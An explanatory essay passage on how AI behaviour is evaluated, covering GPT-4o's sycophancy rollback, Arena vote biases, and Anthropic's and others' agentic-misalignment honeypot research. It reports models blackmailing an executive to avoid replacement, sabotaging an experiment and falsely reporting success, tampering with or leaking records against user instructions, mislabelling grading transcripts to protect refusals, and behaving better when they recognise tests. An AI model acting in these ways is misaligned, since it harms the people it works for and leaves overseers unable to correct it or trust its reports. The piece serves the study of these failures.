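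OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, and its explanation is an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks they may have caused the problem in combination. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation. It had focused too much on short-term feedback, and the replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

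### Why the checks passed

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evals, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to the old and new versions. These users seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users preferred, and how much people used the product. If training had taught the model to earn approval by flattering people, the update would look successful because the test measured approval.

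OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. So when training increased thumbs-up ratings by making the model more sycophantic, the results that OpenAI was watching could all stay the same or improve.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update.

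By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick way to reduce the flattery. Removing what the model had learned meant restoring the previous version's weights, which OpenAI began doing on Monday and which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would block a release over behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and faults of personality, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes to offer new versions first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

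The rule about testers' impressions may matter more than the new sycophancy eval. The eval will catch a repeat of April 2025, but the next missing requirement will probably be something else, and a tester might notice it before anyone has written an eval for it. Some testers will also object to harmless changes, and OpenAI doesn't say how it will distinguish those objections from warranted ones.

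### Choosing a model and changing one

Arena's private tests and OpenAI's new reward both used people's approval as the target, the first to choose among finished models and the second to train one. Choosing among 27 variants can't create a behaviour that none of them has. If all 27 are equally frank, the developer will publish a frank model with a rating that is a little too high. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it can make a model more flattering than any version the developer started with.

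Developers can also combine the two methods. Arena's organisers described Meta's experimental version as customised to optimise for human preference, so Meta had apparently adapted it to voters' preferences before testing it. Meta hasn't said how it did this or how it chose among the 27 variants.

New votes are also a much weaker check on the second method. They would correct the rating of an equally frank model that had been lucky, because the luck doesn't repeat. But a sycophantic model would probably keep getting approval from new users, at least in the short term, because flattery would appeal to them for the same reason it appealed to earlier users. OpenAI's first account said the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which might help if people tire of flattery or regret the decisions it encouraged.

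### How good a measure are votes?

One clear strength of votes is that people's comparisons stay fairly stable over time. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change.

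Voters apparently became harder to please as AI improved. Individual voters grew harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Differences in the prompts' language, content and difficulty didn't explain the change.

Users who give a thumbs-down judge a single answer against what they have come to expect, so a developer who compares this month's ratings with last year's might conclude that an unchanged model has got worse. Chen and colleagues suggest correcting for this with votes on other unchanged models from the same period, which reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. An A/B test avoids most of the problem by comparing two versions at the same time, but it can't correct for users who consistently prefer flattery.

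Presentation also affects votes, or at least correlates with winning them. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After controlling for which model wrote each answer and for other style features, they found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which means winning 52.6% of otherwise even contests. The same increase in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds.

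Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but the evidence doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is a better guide to ability. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Adjusting for formatting alone lowered the correlation to 0.70, a difference that could easily be chance, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.64.

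Better models may organise their answers more clearly, in which case the adjustment removes part of what made them better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show voters the same content with different formatting. Bold text had a much weaker link with winning in conversations where the user had asked at least one follow-up question. Those users may have paid more attention to the content, but because they chose to continue, they may already have differed from other users.

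### Arena as a business

Arena now makes its money from the companies it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep large labs happy. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Arena has published its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check how it turns user votes into ratings, but they can't check the private results that developers chose not to use.

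Arena has also added an alignment ranking, based on whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Users who vote for the more appealing answer could easily miss these faults. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. The ranking doesn't include sycophancy, so a model wouldn't necessarily lose points for calling a user's bad business idea brilliant.

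## Training Claude on a safety evaluation

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test new models for sycophancy before launching them. A developer that has a safety test must also decide whether to train on it. Training on the test will probably improve the score, but the developer may then miss a fault that remains. In May 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of models trained on situations like those in one of its own safety tests and models trained on quite different material.

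### An affair and a 5 p.m. shutdown

In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario from the study, *Agentic Misalignment*, the model plays Alex, an email agent at a company called Summit Bridge. The model is instructed to serve American interests. The emails reveal that the company now prefers a more global outlook, that an executive named Kyle will replace Alex with a new system that afternoon, and that Kyle is having an affair.

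Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 80 runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately takes a harmful action nobody asked for, usually to reach a goal or avoid replacement.

The 96% figure doesn't estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. The researchers revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they ruled out the more ethical options. In the emails, colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the chief executive is on a flight. Anthropic knew of no real case of such blackmail, and it acknowledges that putting both a shutdown and a secret in a short prompt may have encouraged the models to use the secret.

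When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. When they kept only the threat, and the replacement had the same goals as Alex, Opus 4 still blackmailed someone in 86% of runs. Telling it not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the rate from 96% to 37%, so the lack of a stated rule was only part of the problem.

### A sample of a wider fault

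The homeware shop's $100 limit on refunds is a complete requirement. If engineers train an agent until it never exceeds the limit, the shop has what it wanted. In the Summit Bridge scenario, Anthropic used blackmail as one testable example of a broader concern, which was whether a model would turn against the people it works for when that served the model's goals. A model trained only to avoid blackmailing the scenario's executive, Kyle, would be of little use to Anthropic.

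Anthropic later added scenarios in which a model can sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for financial crimes. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave. They sample a huge range of situations, most of which nobody has written down. If a restaurant chain learns which three of its 50 kitchens an inspector will visit and cleans only those, a perfect inspection result is no evidence about the other 47.

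### Training on similar dilemmas

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried the most direct remedy. They had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas with the same structure as the test, collected Claude's responses and discarded those in which it misbehaved. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts. Its average rate of misbehaviour on the three kinds of honeypot fell only from 22% to 15%.

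They got much better results by adding instructions to the system prompt when generating the responses, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They then removed these instructions before training Sonnet 4 on the improved responses. In one of the original transcripts, an AI that inspects boat propellers argues at length that its rival is unsafe, then briefly declines to sabotage it. In one of the improved transcripts, an AI that could alter performance data explains that this would be falsification and looks for a proper way to object.

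Training on the best set of these answers cut misbehaviour to 3%, and a larger set cut it to about 1%. The reasons appeared in the visible answers because the researchers had turned off the models' private reasoning.

The team also ran a broader automated audit, in which one AI model plays out many scenarios with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. Training on the dilemmas didn't improve the audit results, so Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky. A developer that sees a 22% failure rate knows it has a problem, but after the training it sees 1%, even though the model may be about as likely as before to misbehave in other situations.

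They make an exception for narrow problems, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). If a fake message from "the system administrator" works on a model, training on many versions of that message removes most of the problem, and the test still measures what the developer cares about. The exception depends on correctly judging that a fault is narrow. The same weakness might make the model obey a fake message from a doctor, and tests that use only administrator messages wouldn't reveal this.

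### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The team's best training set, which it calls "difficult advice", contained no honeypots. In this data, a user has a dilemma and asks Claude what to do. For example, someone who protects a regional power grid from hackers asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without a person's approval. An automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, but recent attacks have moved faster than staff can approve countermeasures. Claude declines to pick a threshold, asks what caused the earlier outage and suggests ways to speed up approval.

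Nobody in this conversation threatens to replace Claude, and Claude has no tools it could use to misbehave. Yet training on 3 million tokens of such conversations worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas. The model trained on the conversations also had the best overall result on an older version of the audit.

The researchers then removed steps from the process that had produced the data:

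| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good decisions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, decisions with reasons | about 29 million | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas with reasons, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, questions not rewritten | – | 2% |
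| Difficult advice, answers not rewritten | – | 19% |

In the most important rewriting step, a fresh copy of Claude revised each answer using the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's long prose description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, training on the advice data was barely better than no extra training, so the subject of the conversations alone can't explain the improvement.

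This result also complicates the comparison with the dilemmas, because the advice answers had been carefully rewritten based on the constitution, whereas the dilemma answers had benefited only from extra instructions. The advice data may have done better on the audit because it was less like the test, because its answers were better, or both. A fairer experiment would involve rewriting the dilemma answers in the same way and then auditing both models, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report one.

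### What happened in released models

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 runs of the honeypots. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 without honeypots, partly on conversations in which the user is the one tempted to do something unethical. Opus 4.5 also scored close to perfectly. However, Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training data.

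This agrees with the experiments on Sonnet 4, but it is weaker evidence because the two models differ in size and in much of their other training. On the wider audit, Sonnet 4.5's overall misbehaviour score was more than 50% better than Sonnet 4's. Sonnet 4.5 probably improved for several reasons, and its near-zero honeypot score gave little indication of how much it had improved.

The scores of later models need similar caution. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But when Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it chose not to publish full results for the honeypots. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, so the company did not trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations.

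### Training on the specification itself

Kutasov and colleagues think Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved because their safety training consisted almost entirely of chats. When these models worked as agents, they relied on what they had learned about AI in pretraining, probably including science fiction in which machines resist being switched off. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name.

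The researchers tried to change those expectations by training on generated articles, podcast transcripts and other documents that discuss the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other honeypots, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large collection of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

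The 65% and the 1% from difficult advice measure different things. The 65% is for a model with only a small amount of general chat training, tested on blackmail alone. In separate experiments, models that started with this material kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic now trains its released models with a combination of documents, carefully written answers and reinforcement learning.

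Documents can teach a model about a character without fully teaching it to behave like that character. After the training, models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and the difference persisted in Opus 4.5. Still, models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it.

Training on a prose specification lets a developer keep the eval as a check. The constitution doesn't mention the Summit Bridge scenario, so a model that behaves well there has applied general principles to a case its developer never spelled out. If training includes hundreds of near copies of that case, the same behaviour is much weaker evidence that the model can apply those principles.

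*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes a similar experiment with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Researchers trained the models on a written safety specification and tested them on 26 evals of covert behaviour, such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The models still acted covertly on a few of the evals, and sometimes misquoted the specification to justify breaking it.

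### Checking behaviour against a written rule

*SpecEval* used short prompts to test whether models follow their developers' published specifications. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) compared models' behaviour in longer simulated jobs with the same kind of document. In one job, an agent works on the laptop of Marcus, who is closing his start-up and hiding from its investors that he paid himself $35,000.

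Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should refuse to help with illicit behaviour but must not act as an enforcer of laws or morality. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed the payment from the company's records when Marcus asked. In another, it discovered the deception and warned investors from Marcus's laptop, even though he had told it to stop taking actions. Both responses break the Model Spec, under which the model should refuse and take no further action.

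The second run would pass a test that only checked whether the agent had helped Marcus. Rewarding agents for passing that test during training could encourage them to report their users, just as a test set without undeserved refunds encouraged the shop's agent to pay everyone. A useful test of adherence has to penalise both errors. Lynch and colleagues couldn't make the same comparison for Gemini, because Google has not published an equivalent specification.

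For this scenario, the researchers measured the frequency of only one of the two errors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.6 in eight and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. These samples are too small to rank the models reliably, and the researchers had developed the scenario by searching for failures in particular models.

### When the model recognises a test

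In 2025, Opus 4 already behaved differently when it judged a scenario to be a test. Anthropic ran a version of the blackmail scenario 500 times with an extra instruction to decide first whether the situation was real. Opus 4 called it a test in 64.8% of runs and real in 21.4%. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs it called a test, compared with 55.1% of the runs it called real.

In the remaining 13.8%, it didn't commit to an answer. Even if it had blackmailed Kyle in all of these cases, its overall blackmail rate would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% without the extra instruction. Just raising the possibility of a test therefore seems to have changed the score a great deal. But a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what drives its behaviour, so the experiment can't establish what Opus 4 "believed".

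Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted more often than Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute found such remarks in 16.6% of its scenarios for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic expects that the increase is related to training Sonnet 4.5 on a wider range of situations similar to the tests. Training on honeypots can teach a model to recognise them as well as to avoid the misbehaviour they invite.

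To find out how much this recognition mattered, the researchers looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that distinguished, for example, a test from an ordinary conversation. They then suppressed those patterns while the model worked, a technique called activation steering. They used three kinds of honeypot:

- On 100 dilemmas similar to those in its training, Sonnet 4.5 normally never misbehaved, and it mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time. With recognition suppressed, misbehaviour rose to at most 8–9%, close to Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%.
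- On 50 research-sabotage scenarios, it rose from zero to a few per cent, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%.
- On the financial-crime scenarios, it stayed at zero.

In the worst case, recognising the test could account for most of the improvement on the dilemmas that resembled the training data, but only a small part of the improvement on research sabotage. Suppressing random patterns of the same strength produced no misbehaviour on the dilemmas, so the steering probably did more than confuse the model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* stresses that these results don't mean the model is secretly misaligned, since it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

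For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the parts of training that it suspected of making the model more likely to recognise tests. An early version of the model mentioned tests less often, but by the end of training the rate was back to about Sonnet 4.5's level. Anthropic's best guess is that this happened because it had taught the model to think about why a user might be asking something, and a test is sometimes a sensible explanation.

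Suppressing Opus 4.5's recognition of honeypots had less effect on its behaviour. Misbehaviour rose slightly on the blackmail test and stayed the same on the other two kinds of honeypot. Leaving honeypots out of training therefore seems to have helped, although the model could still recognise them. Anthropic also stopped using these honeypots as its main evidence about agentic misalignment.

Training on principles doesn't avoid the problem either. In the experiment with a written safety specification, the share of runs in which o4-mini remarked on being tested rose from 0.9% to 5.5%.

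### New failures in new settings

In summer 2026, after blackmail scores had been near zero for months, Lynch and colleagues looked for different failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader overrules the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it replaced a file with zeros so that the procedure had no effect, then reported success.

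No Claude model interfered secretly in this scenario, but Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team it had. Opus 4.5 misbehaved in another scenario, where a fictional Anthropic was publishing a misleading safety result. When the model couldn't contact outsiders itself, it gave evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her word a question that would expose the problem. She posted the question in a channel shared with safety researchers at other companies.

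A third failure concerns models that grade other models. Lynch and colleagues gave Claude models 18 transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction, for example to help with mass surveillance. The graders had to say whether that model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

When told that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train the refusals away, Opus 4.8 wrongly labelled them "compliant" 74.4% of the time. When told that the "compliant" label would have that effect, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label 11.1% of the time under the first prompt. The transcripts featured causes that Claude models tend to defend, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is a more trustworthy grader in general. With a stricter definition of compliance, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time.

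In these failures, unlike blackmail to avoid a shutdown, the models mostly acted on moral objections. Teaching a model to reason about ethics wouldn't obviously prevent such failures, and it might make some of them more likely. No published experiment compares how models trained with and without the difficult advice data behave in these scenarios.

The grading failure is also a reason to trust the audits less. Sonnet 4.5 scored the transcripts in Opus 4.5's audit, and a grader that shares the tested model's values may overlook faults they have in common. Advice about ethics also doesn't fix every cause of misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in badly designed training environments, and such cheating can lead to sabotage.

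### Does the test stay held out?

Kutasov and colleagues value the blackmail test partly because it is held out, meaning that nothing in their recommended training data resembles it. They also ran their experiments on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenario, so it couldn't have been in the pretraining data. But they used the honeypot scores to decide which data to keep, and they describe trying many versions of a dataset as one of the most important parts of the work. Ai2 would put a test used this way in its development suite, with the benchmarks that guide a recipe.

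Luck is a small part of the problem. Suppose a team tests 20 datasets with 1,000 runs each, and all of them reduce the true rate of misbehaviour to 3%. The luckiest dataset should appear to reduce it to about 2%. Selecting the best result can't make an ineffective method appear to cut misbehaviour from 22% to 1%.

A model's recognition of honeypots is harder to deal with because it produces a repeatable fall in the score, which more runs of the same test wouldn't correct. If one dataset makes a model more honest and another makes it better at spotting honeypots, both may lower the score by the same amount. A developer who keeps whatever lowers the score could therefore select for recognition without training on a honeypot.

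A second test helps if it differs enough from the first and the developer rarely uses it. The automated audit covers far more situations than the honeypots, but Anthropic also runs such assessments during training and uses the results to improve its models. Outside testers can keep their scenarios secret from the developer. The UK AI Security Institute tested Sonnet 4.5 shortly before release, but its scenarios were partly based on Anthropic's auditing tool and the original blackmail scenario, so this check wasn't fully independent.

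Records of real work avoid the problem of artificial scenarios. Before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, its staff used the model for programming while another model reviewed about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's actions. Anthropic found no increase in concerning behaviour. This is good evidence about ordinary programming, but such work seldom gives a model both a reason to blackmail someone and the means to do it.

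Lynch and colleagues want to turn their new scenarios into fixed, shared tests that treat every developer's models equally. This would allow fairer comparisons than their current search for failures. But developers could tune their models against the scenarios, and descriptions of them could end up in later models' pretraining data, so outside testers would still need unpublished scenarios of their own.
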